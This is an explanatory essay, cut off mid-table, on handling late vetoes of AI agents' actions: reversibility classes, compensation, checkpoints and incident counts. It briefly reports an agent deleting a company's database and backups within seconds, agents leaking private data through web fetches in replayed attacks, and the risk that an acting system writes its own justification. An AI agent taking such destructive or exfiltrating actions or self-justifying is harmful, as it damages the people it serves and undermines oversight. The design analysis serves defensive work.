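# Designing remedies when an AI agent's action is overturned partway through a task

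## What is left behind when a veto comes late

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside services and sending messages. The model at the centre, usually a large language model, produces only text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request such as "pay this account this amount". Ordinary program code then carries out the request and returns the result to the model. A long task is a sequence of these calls.

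Some tool calls only read information, such as a search through a price list. Others change something outside the agent by, for example, editing a file, moving money or sending a message. Such a change is an *effect*. The *overseer* is the person or system with authority to reject what the agent does, such as a manager, a customer or an automated policy check. A *late veto* is a rejection that arrives after the action has had an effect. Rejecting the action is then not enough, because somebody also has to work out what to do about the changes already made.

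A veto becomes late when a change *commits*, a term from databases. A database *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them happen or none does. A bank transfer, for instance, must take money from one account and add it to another. The database can discard the changes until the transaction commits. Committing makes them final and lets other people see and use them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to agents by treating an agent's whole task as one unit. If the result fails validation, the system must reverse the intermediate effects or make up for them.

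*Cordon* (2026), a design for giving agents transactions, states the condition for a commit formally. Let C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t) stand for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at time t. Then

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

A transaction T may commit only if it is valid under the constraints of that moment, its external effects E are still *staged* (prepared but held back), and the system can still restore the local state, W and D. The subscript t matters most for a veto, because an overseer who says no changes the intent, the authority or the policy. Before the commit, that change makes T invalid, and the system can discard it without harm. After the commit, the effects in E have reached other people's systems, and *Cordon* offers only an audit trail and compensation for them, not rollback.

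### How a veto comes to be late

Late vetoes arise because people do not examine every action beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have by default replaced the prompts with an automated check of each action. Human overseers increasingly see finished work. At the company Nuro, for example, agents run overnight and have code changes ready for review by morning, according to the same announcement.

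Review of that sort can still be in time for a proposed code change, which is a staged effect that a reviewer can reject by closing it. But Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the same review comes too late if the agent's tests have already called an outside service. Their general rule is that a checkpoint belongs before the consequential step, because one that appears after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late".

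Users' experience with agents has the same effect. Anthropic's usage study found that newcomers to Claude Code approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which seems right. This shift also means that more of the overseer's objections arrive mid-task, when some steps are already done.

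Slow approval has a similar result. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reported that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Waiting does no damage in itself, but whatever the agent finished before it asked stays in place, and meanwhile a colleague may build on an edited file or a refund period may run out.

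The speed and volume of agents' work also make errors hard to catch in time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Anthropic is an extreme case, which the paper treats as a possible leading indicator for other companies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs, so a human overseer may not catch an error at all.

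A late veto may come after an irreversible action even if such actions are rare, because a task contains many tool calls. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If those calls fell at random, a task of fifty calls would include at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). They presumably cluster in work such as purchasing and correspondence, though, whereas nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering.

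### An invented example: the glove order

The following case is invented. A clinic uses a purchasing agent, and the agent is switching the clinic's disposable gloves from supplier A to supplier B. The task has five steps:

1. The agent edits the shared order spreadsheet.
2. It cancels the standing order with supplier A.
3. It pays supplier B a deposit of $6,000, refundable less 5%.
4. It emails 40 members of staff about the change.
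5. It signs a one-year contract with supplier B.

Between steps 4 and 5, the clinic's manager vetoes the switch. Meanwhile, a colleague has edited the spreadsheet further.

The veto prevents step 5 but does not undo the other four steps. Restoring the old copy of the spreadsheet would erase the colleague's edits along with the agent's. Only supplier A can reinstate the standing order. Supplier B will return $5,700 and keep $300. The 40 emails have already reached their recipients. Worse, the clinic is now in a position that nobody chose. It has cancelled its order with supplier A and has no contract with supplier B, so if the agent simply stops when the manager vetoes the plan, the clinic is left without a standing supply of gloves.

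Four remedies are available, and a case like this one will probably need several of them together:

- *Rollback* restores a saved earlier state, such as the spreadsheet as it stood before step 1.
- *Compensation* takes a new action to cancel an earlier effect as far as possible, such as claiming the deposit back, and leaves a *residue*, here the $300.
- *Replay* or *forward completion* keeps the task going in corrected form, either by running it again from a saved point or by amending what remains until the outcome is acceptable.
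- *Escalation* stops automatic action and passes the choice of remedy to a person with the authority to make it.

Writers do not always distinguish rollback from compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "rollback" for a procedure that executes an inverse operation on the outside system for every operation committed since a checkpoint. In the terms above, that is compensation, because the inverse is a new action and the original still happened. The paper also acknowledges that some operations, such as sending an email, have no inverse.

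### How a veto differs from a technical failure

Suppose the payment to supplier B had timed out. The agent would not know whether the money had gone through, and a second attempt might pay the deposit twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) addresses this classic recovery problem, in which an error message from a remote service does not prove that nothing happened there. The manager's veto also leaves a task half done, but it differs from a timeout in three respects.

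The action worked as intended. Supplier B has the money and the payment log records a success, so there is no error for a program to catch. Retrying, the standard response to a failure, would make matters worse. When Shi and DiFranzo audited public documents about agents, they classed retries as reliability and counted as recovery only ways to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an effect outside the system.

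The trigger, too, is a judgement by someone with authority. Unlike a timeout, a veto has reasons and a scope, and the right remedy depends on both. If the manager distrusts supplier B, the clinic should go back to supplier A. If the manager objects only to the price, a better offer from B might settle it with the deposit left where it is. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* has a rule that comes close to covering vetoes: a policy that authorises an action under some condition φ also authorises the compensation if φ later becomes false. The rule settles whether the compensation is permitted, provided that somebody wrote φ down. But "the manager still agrees" can become false for reasons no program observes, and the program cannot work out from that change alone which of the four effects the manager wants undone.

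Finally, a veto calls the agent's judgement into question. A network fault gives no reason to think the plan was bad, so the agent that made it is a sensible candidate to resume it. After a veto, the same agent would be repairing a situation caused by its own reading of the task. It may also be the main source of information about what happened. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted can also generate the explanation and validation that justify the action.

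A late veto calls the agent's planning into question but does not refute it. When Anthropic had its model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and 5% came because the user had changed the requirements. If the clinic's budget fell this morning and the manager vetoes the switch for that reason, the veto is no evidence against the agent's planning. But at the moment of the veto, the software usually cannot tell whether the manager is responding to changed circumstances or criticizing the agent's work.

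Most research on recovery concerns failures. In *Agentic Transaction*, for example, recovery begins when validation fails. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, coded 435 works and found that only 27 expose any rollback mechanism. None of the 435 scores the rollback of a tool's side effects after the authority for them has lapsed, which is roughly the survey's closest category to a late veto. Shi and DiFranzo's audit found a similar pattern in a smaller, hand-picked set of 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers. Two clearly described recovery and 38 did so in part. A single coder made these judgements, and they cover only what the documents disclose, so the systems may have better controls than the counts suggest.

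The results of failure research therefore carry over to vetoes only in part. The recovery methods carry over well because a refund is itself an operation that needs permission and can fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery* notes of compensations generally. A clinic that wants its deposit back needs the same logs and the same checks on uncertain outcomes as a clinic whose payment timed out. The success rates do not carry over as well, because an experiment in which a tool breaks and the agent recovers does not test whether the agent can interpret an objection, or whether anyone should let it choose the remedy.

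### The Carnegie Mellon incident study

Evidence from outside experiments comes mostly from incident records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, published in November 2026 by Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, analyzes 695 documented incidents involving agents. The team started with two public repositories of AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June. They searched by the names of 98 agent products, by the repositories' "agentic" tag and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

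The team then checked each candidate against its linked news reports and dropped 255: 135 did not involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. On a test batch of 50, two researchers agreed well about what to keep (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The search was less reliable. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, the team found 23 that belonged in the study, which would mean roughly 230 missing incidents overall.

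Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the 695 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups with the rest of the team over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 failure modes. They also coded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each contribution the agent made, or high if the agent led and the person only delegated, approved or observed. Both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents, then divided the rest between them. Their agreement (κ) on those 139 was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high.

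Three of the 12 modes bear directly on late vetoes:

| Failure mode | What it means | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop the action before it takes effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop, override or take over, and does not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
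| No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain a meaningful remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

An incident can fall under more than one mode, so the three totals do not add up to 144 separate cases. The totals also mix two kinds of problem. At low autonomy, "no effective repair" mostly concerns things an AI system said, such as a false claim about a person that returned after its removal. Only the 20 high-autonomy cases resemble the glove order, where somebody wants a completed action reversed. The "no timely intervention" row is lopsided because an agent working alone can finish before anyone reacts, as one did when it deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds.

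These counts can't be converted into rates of occurrence because the repositories don't record how many tasks agents carried out or how many vetoes overseers issued. They collect what became public, which Wang and colleagues say may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Failures that an organisation caught internally seldom appear. If the clinic recovered its $5,700, reinstated the old order and sent 40 apologies, no journalist would write about it, so the record contains especially few late vetoes that ended well.

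Comparing autonomy levels requires the same caution. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall largely in the later years, so differences between levels may partly reflect newer products or changes in what reporters covered. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the relative size of the counts. The repositories also do not record whether an outcome could be undone, so the coders had to take that from news reports. Where a report mentioned no attempt at repair, they had no basis for coding one as failed.

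## Which actions can be taken back

Reversibility is hard to enter in an incident record because it depends on who tries to reverse the outcome, when they try, and which consequences count. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition from classical planning theory, which calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This definition mentions none of those three factors. It suits a puzzle in which one player makes every move and can see the whole board. It fits the clinic's purchasing agent less well, because two suppliers, 40 members of staff and a colleague editing the same spreadsheet can also change the situation.

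A definition exact enough for a late veto needs three parameters. The *boundary* B is the set of effects that count. The *principal* p is the person or program whose existing authority and tools are available for the recovery. The time t is the moment at which recovery begins. An action a is then reversible, relative to B, p and t, if

∃ u ∈ Ops(p, t) such that u(s_t) = s′ within B

Ops(p, t) is the set of all sequences of operations that p has the authority and the means to perform at time t. The state of the world at time t is s_t, and s′ is the state it would be in then if action a had never happened but everyone else's later work had.

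Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make the boundary and the principal explicit in a scheme for classifying agents' tool calls. They also distinguish restoring the starting state from keeping what other people have done since. Restoring the clinic's old spreadsheet achieves only the first. The s′ in the definition requires both, which is usually what an overseer wants, but s′ can be unclear. If the colleague added a row because of the agent's edit, nobody can be sure what the sheet would look like without the edit.

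Actions become harder to reverse over time. In the agent software that Eisenach, George and colleagues describe in *L3M* (2026), the system saves a file's old contents before the agent changes it, but the saved copy lasts only until Git, the version-control program that stores it, clears out old data. Other people's work also shortens the time available for reversing an action. *Reflections on Undo*, a theoretical paper on undo commands, notes that in shared work others may have acted on an object between a user's mistake and the decision to undo it. An action correctly labelled reversible when the agent took it may therefore no longer be reversible when the veto arrives.

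### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact restoration:

1. Somebody recorded the prior state in full, through a version history or a copy made before the action.
2. The principal can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first of the three conditions. For example, the clinic may have a complete record of its standing order with supplier A, including sizes and delivery days, and still be unable to reinstate it. Disclosure is harder to repair, because the staff would remember what they had read even if the clinic deleted all 40 emails from its mail server.

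Eisenach and colleagues use a separate label, *agent-reversible*, when the software can restore the agent's own state but the action's effect may already be visible to the outside world. A developer who registers a kind of action as reversible must prove mathematically that undoing it restores exactly the earlier state, but registering it as irreversible requires no evidence. The proof covers an abstract model of the operation, and showing that the real software matches the model is a separate task.

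### The five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely the agent may act:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes within the declared boundary | Act |
| R1, restorable | The prior state is on record, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify |
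| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without authorisation |

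Each class assumes that a call succeeds as requested, so the scheme fits vetoes better than malfunctions. A call with several effects takes the class of the effect that is hardest to reverse. The line between restorable (R1) and compensable (R2) calls is strict. In one database test, deleting a table that the agent had just created left an empty internal bookkeeping table behind, which is enough to make the call that created the table compensable. The classes do not measure harm, since a compensable action can hurt people before anyone compensates for it.

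*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides effects differently because its software has to decide how to carry out a call as well as how to recover from it. The categories depend on whether a later action can compensate for an effect and whether the software can delay it. *Reversible* effects, such as database writes and purchases that can be refunded at a cost, happen immediately, and the software compensates for them if the task fails. *Bufferable* effects, such as writes to local files, can wait until the task commits. *Irreversible-gated* effects, such as emails and transfers, have to wait because no later action can reverse them.

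"Reversible" in Atomix thus spans R1 and R2, and it assumes that someone has written the compensation. Atomix counts a database write as reversible, while Waghmare and Sufi label one general database-writing tool R4. In their tests, that tool committed every change before it returned, and a change could be reversed only if the old values had been saved beforehand. Each label can be right for its own setup. Reversibility also depends on timing, which R0 to R4 do not capture. An email in Atomix's queue can be discarded without consequence, but it is irreversible once released.

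### POLAR's numerical score

Classes are coarse, since a $1 fee and a $5,000 fee can both be R2. Kang and colleagues use a score between 0 and 1 instead. POLAR is a gate that checks each proposed change before the agent makes it, by looking for later calls that would reverse it. A human curator has written down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed, with a weight w for confidence in the entry. Each reversing step u then receives a score φ(u):

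- An exact inverse scores w.
- An action that is reversible only while some condition holds scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − w_loss), where w_loss is the weight the curator gives to the loss, such as a cancellation fee.
- Using up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate, scores 0, and so does an effect on the outside world such as an email.

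The whole reversing sequence π gets the score of its weakest step, φ(π) = min φ(u), and the gate refuses anything below 0.80.

This example scores the first three steps of the glove order with invented weights. The spreadsheet edit has an exact inverse that the curator trusts fully, so it scores 1. The deposit has w = 0.95, and its 5% fee gives w_loss = 0.05, so it scores 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. The curator is less sure that supplier A will take the clinic back (w = 0.90) and expects somewhat worse terms (w_loss = 0.10), so that step scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The minimum is 0.81, and the sequence passes the gate. Adding the emails lowers the minimum to 0, and the sequence fails.

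A sequence of ten compensations that each score 0.81 also scores 0.81, although their fees add up. POLAR calculates a cumulative loss, but only to choose among sequences that have already passed. A score of 0.81 can also mean either a free remedy that the curator is 81% confident in or a remedy that the curator is certain of but that loses 19%. In practice, the score is close to a set of classes, since the 979 approved sequences in one of Kang and colleagues' analyses took only four values (1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810).

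Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but on retail tasks the reward of one model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scoring may not have caused the airline gains, because a stripped-down version that found no way to reverse any airline call, and so refused nearly every change, gained about as much as the full version (0.087 points, against 0.080 for the full version). The experiments never ran the reversing sequences, so they do not show that the sequences work.

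The retail losses matter for late vetoes because the calls POLAR blocked most often there were returns, exchanges and cancellations of orders, which an agent would use to compensate for a mistaken purchase. These calls often have no inverse of their own, so a gate that checks only whether a call is reversible will block remedies too.

### Labels for 536 real tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call tools. They classed most of the tools (333) as having no effects (R0). Of the other 203, they classed 115 (56.7%) as irreversible (R4), 49 as restorable or compensable (31 R1 and 18 R2), and 39 as R3.

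These labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and they apply to tools rather than individual calls. An agent may edit a thousand files for every email it sends. This may partly explain why only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, compared with 21.5% of the tools here.

MCP already lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no hints, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes most of these hints as an aid to deciding when to ask for confirmation, and tells developers not to trust hints from untrusted servers. None of the four indicates whether a change can be undone. The documentation contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, but sending an email only adds something and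 still can't be taken back, while deleting a file that has a backup is destructive and easy to reverse.

To compare the two kinds of label, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0 and open-world tools R4. The remaining tools became R3 if their changes were destructive and R1 if not. The labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare (24.5%). Disagreement was more common among tools with effects, because the two sets of labels agree on most tools that only read. Of the 178 compared tools that the registry labels as having effects, 95 (53%) differed. These included all 13 compensable tools, since no combination of hints translates into R2. Worse, ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi consider irreversible had hints that marked them as read-only.

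The registry's labels are not ground truth either. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and left two unrated. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample deliberately over-represents the small classes. Weighting each class by its size gives a match rate of roughly 74% for the whole registry, or 60% for the tools that have effects.

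The R1 result is the most worrying, because an agent may act first in this class and tell people afterwards. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, the review left one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The review cannot settle which labels are correct, since its only reviewer saw the AI's suggestions and approved some that contained errors. But if almost every "restorable" label changes on a second reading, an agent should not act on such a label alone. Waghmare and Sufi trace the disagreements partly to different assumptions about who might observe a change (the boundary) and who would carry out the repair (the principal).

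Some of these disagreements have no right answer as long as labels are assigned by tool name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, Safari restored the box empty, and all three lost the contents of a rich-text editor. The registry labels "close tab" R3, although whether it is restorable depends on the browser and the page.

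Waghmare and Sufi's rules use a call's arguments as well as its name, which helps, but arguments can also mislead. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, may call a function that changes data.

The class of a call can also depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent that has read private data can leak it through a request for a web page. Once a session has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises to R4 any call that can send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, including 29 successful attacks that they could tie to a particular action. Their rule would have required approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that requires it before every write. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The rule caught the 11 additional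 attacks only because it treats web fetches as possible leaks, so the result mainly supports that one choice. The MCP project is considering whether software should evaluate some hints at run time instead of fixing them in advance.

### Three hard cases

If an agent deletes a message after the customer has read it, Waghmare and Sufi would still call the message irreversible, as would Mohammadi and colleagues. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. It counts an action as compensable if a further action leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions. Zhai, Li and Wang therefore judge by the user's goal, while Waghmare and Sufi take into account what the reader now knows. A correction is good enough if the message gave the wrong meeting room, but no correction would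 make the outcome acceptable if the message sent a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person. Whether a correction is enough thus depends on the message's content, which a label for "send email" does not record.

An action's class can change when a refund window closes. If a supplier will return a deposit, minus 5%, until Friday, the payment is R2 on Thursday but R3 at best on Saturday, when any refund depends on the supplier's goodwill. POLAR can attach a condition to a reversal, and Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for undo windows, but both schemes classify the call before it happens. For a late veto, somebody has to store the deadline with the effect and check it again when the overseer objects.

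The third case is a meeting that an agent moves in a shared calendar. The entry is easy to move back, but the calendar has also notified the participants, and one of them may have bought a train ticket. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change with incidental notifications by the change alone, and they acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would choose a higher class. Their convention is sensible before the action, since much office software sends notifications and an agent that asked every time would be useless. After a veto, however, it leaves out the consequences of the notification, which are what need remedying. Moving the meeting back sends a second notification and does nothing about the ticket. Recording the notification as a separate effect with its own class would avoid this omission.

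### What to assume about an unknown tool

Many MCP servers ship without hints, so agents regularly encounter tools that nobody has classified. Waghmare and Sufi treat such a tool as R4 unless it has hints from a trusted source. By default, MCP also treats an unlabelled tool as one that makes destructive changes and reaches outside parties. L3M similarly treats unregistered kinds of effect as irreversible.

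In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite default for software that compensates for an agent's earlier calls when a task fails. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Their example is printing, which has no "unprint" operation. Raising an error for every such tool would interfere with ordinary work. They call the assumption a simplification and leave for future work the options of letting the user decide or having a language model judge whether the tool has side effects.

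Treating unknown tools as irreversible gives overseers more requests to review. If all 536 tools in the registry arrived unlabelled, an agent would have to ask before using any of them, including the 364 that Waghmare and Sufi place in R0 or R1. Overseers who already approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do, would probably not read the extra requests carefully.

It is easy to assume that a tool without a compensation has no side effects, but this assumption fails in the worst cases. A tool may lack a compensation because it changes nothing or because its effects can't be reversed. The registry has 333 tools with no effect and 115 irreversible ones, so the assumption would be right for about three-quarters of the tools in those two groups. It would be wrong for the rest, which do things like disclose information or permanently delete data. In the glove order, RAC's default would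 treat the 40 emails as if they had changed nothing, and the manager could take a completed recovery to mean that no trace of the switch remained.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 500 emails that it should have held back. It released none when the researchers classified the emails correctly, but 300 when they deliberately misclassified them.

A system can use one default before a call and the other after a veto, though. Before a call, it has to decide whether to interrupt a person, and the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. Once a person has vetoed an action, the system has to establish whether the remedy is complete. Perera and colleagues' objection to raising errors mostly doesn't apply at that stage, because ordinary work has already stopped. Listing a call as "effect unknown, not reversed" takes only one line in a report, so there is little reason to assume that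 the call did nothing.

### Classifying the glove order

If the spreadsheet keeps a version history and the clinic's staff count as outsiders only for the emails, the five steps come out as follows:

| Step | Class when the agent acts | Class at the veto | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit the spreadsheet | R1 | R1 or R3 | The old cells are on record; if the colleague has changed the same cells, a person must sort them out |
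| 2. Cancel the standing order | R3 | R3 | Only supplier A can reinstate it |
| 3. Pay the deposit | R2 | R2 | A refund costs a known $300, as long as supplier B still offers it |
| 4. Email the staff | R4 | R4 | 40 people have received the message |
| 5. Sign the contract | R3, or R2 if the clinic can leave for a fixed fee | Nothing to reverse | The veto came before the signature |

How to classify the emails in step 4 is uncertain because it depends on who counts as the principal. If the principal is the clinic as a whole, no outsider has received anything, and a correction could easily set everyone straight, which would make the step compensable. If the principal is the agent or the manager, 40 other people have the message and may have acted on it, for instance by giving away the remaining stock of supplier A's gloves. R4 is the safer assumption until somebody has asked them. But if the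 staff count as outsiders, so does the colleague, and the spreadsheet edit is no longer strictly R1 after the colleague has seen it.

The worst effect sets the class, so the task as a whole is R4 and its POLAR score is 0. That rating is useful when deciding whether to ask the manager beforehand. After the veto, it doesn't reflect that the clinic can still recover $5,700 and most of its spreadsheet, so a remedy has to be chosen for each effect separately. The class also doesn't show which effect to deal with first. The cancelled standing order will leave the clinic without gloves, while the emails probably do little damage even though their class is one worse.

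## Rollback to an earlier state

The spreadsheet edit is the only one of the four completed steps in the glove order that might be rolled back, because supplier A, supplier B and the staff now control what the other three changed. Rollback comes from databases, which can undo unfinished work exactly, but only under certain conditions. Most rollbacks that fail outside databases fail because one of those conditions is missing.

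### How a database undoes a transaction

A database that may have to undo a transaction records each old value in a log before overwriting it. If the transaction fails or someone cancels it, the database works through that transaction's log entries from newest to oldest and puts each old value back. Suppose a transaction raises a stock count from 20 to 30 and then to 45. The log holds 20 and then 30. Undoing the newest change first restores 30 and then the original 20, while the opposite order would leave the count at 30.

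Some databases hold a transaction's changes in a private buffer and discard the buffer if the transaction fails. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents that work on the same files or servers, points out that agents often can't buffer their changes or roll them back. Nobody can put a live group of servers or another company's service into a private buffer, and the software that runs the agent has no general way to return either to an earlier state.

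Both methods also rely on isolation. Until the transaction commits, the database stops other users from building on its changes, so putting an old value back harms nobody. After the commit, other people can read the new stock count and change it again, so restoring the old count of 20 might wipe out somebody else's update. The ordinary ROLLBACK command therefore covers only open transactions.

An agent can commit changes before anyone has looked at them. For example, the database-writing tool that Waghmare and Sufi label irreversible commits each change before it returns a result. When they used it on SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs, a ROLLBACK sent afterwards had no active transaction to undo. Their test program could still restore the saved old value with a new update, which took effect only if the row still held the agent's value. The update worked when somebody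 had since edited a different row, and left that row alone, but it changed nothing when somebody had edited the same row, so the later value survived.

### What coding agents' checkpoints save

Outside databases, rollback usually relies on a *snapshot*, a copy of the state at one moment. Version-control programs such as Git keep a series of saved versions, which users can compare, return to and combine. Git calls each saved version a "commit". Unlike the commit of a transaction, a Git commit stays on the developer's machine until somebody sends it elsewhere.

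Coding agents now take automatic snapshots, called checkpoints. Their coverage varies widely, according to the makers' documentation. The table below draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Cursor's documentation for its coding agent (a version from July 2025), Docker's *Snapshots*, and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

| Agent | What it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
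| Claude Code | Edits by its own file-editing tools, at each user prompt, and the conversation | Changes from shell commands, most edits by helper agents, most edits from outside the session, linked files |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | People's manual edits |
| Docker's agent | Project files, in a separate Git repository | Files that the project tells Git to ignore, new files over 2 MiB |
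| Replit's agent | Project files, settings, the conversation and the database | A rollback leaves the development database alone unless the user selects it, and never touches the production database (the one real customers use) |

These omissions matter most for destructive actions. If Claude Code deletes a file with a shell command instead of its editing tool, its checkpoint can't restore the file. Developers often tell Git to ignore files that contain passwords and local settings, which keeps them out of the project's history, so there may be no other copy.

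The tools in the table use two designs. Claude Code and Cursor track the agent's edits, so a rollback leaves a colleague's other files alone but misses anything the agent changed by other means. Docker and Replit copy the project, so a rollback reverses more of the agent's changes but also discards more work done by others. Replit warns that a rollback removes all changes made after the checkpoint, which would include a colleague's work.

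Claude Code, Replit's agent and Tabnine's coding agent save the conversation as well. Tabnine's also saves the tool call it was about to make, so it can propose the call again after a restore. Claude Code lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring both after a veto returns the agent to a point before the objection, so the overseer has to state it again. Restoring only the files keeps the objection, but the conversation then describes work that no longer exists, and the agent may rely on that description.

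Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. None of the tools in the table could recover the glove deposit. Eisenach and colleagues state that rewinding an agent in L3M restores its files but does not undo a web request that has already left the machine.

### Preparing the inverse before the action

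Git and the checkpoint tools save old files without knowing what the agent will do next. For other kinds of state, somebody has to work out in advance what a reversal would need. Lyu and colleagues build this into every tool that changes something. Each tool has three parts:

1. *Prepare* runs immediately before the action and saves everything the inverse will need.
2. *Execute* makes the change.
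3. *Reverse* is a self-contained script that restores the state from before the change.

One example is the command DROP DATABASE foo, which deletes the database called foo and everything in it. The command contains only the database's name, so nobody can work out from it which tables foo had or what they held. The prepare step therefore copies the table definitions and all the rows so that the reverse script can load them again. It has to make this copy just before the command runs, because last night's backup would lack this morning's entries.

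Some actions take little preparation to reverse. The tool needs only the old number to reverse a change in how many copies of a service are running. Lyu and colleagues give sending external mail and making a payment as examples of actions that cannot be reversed. CoAgent ranks its agents in a fixed order when they start, and it holds back an irreversible call until every agent ranked before the caller has committed.

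CoAgent deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits, on the assumption that nobody will want to undo anything after that. This makes sense for its purpose, which is to stop concurrent agents from spoiling each other's work. But a late veto often arrives after the session has ended. An operator who wants to be able to reverse an action the next day has to keep the copy until then, which means paying for storage and retaining data that somebody wanted to delete.

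Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, compared undoing a change with and without a saved copy of the earlier state. They changed the written instructions of a simulated airline's customer-service agent, undid the change, and checked whether each test task had the same outcome as before. With a stored copy of the old instructions, the agent's results returned to normal, within the variation between repeated runs. Without one, software had to generate the undo from scratch. Three such undos left the share of tasks with their original outcome 16 percentage points below the level for repeated runs of an unchanged agent (95% interval 7 to 27 points). The comparison covers only 30 tasks and one kind of change, but the gap is large, even though the software only had to restore a piece of text. A deleted customer database could not realistically be regenerated this way.

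### How a perfect restoration can destroy later work

A saved copy is necessary for rollback, but writing it back can do damage of its own. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file:

- A *whole snapshot* writes the saved copy back whatever has happened since.
- An *unchanged-only guard* does the same, but only if the file is exactly as the agent left it.
- A *three-way merge* compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes.

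They crossed these methods with four scenarios and four small text files, which gave 48 observations. All four files behaved alike in every combination:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole snapshot | Unchanged-only guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
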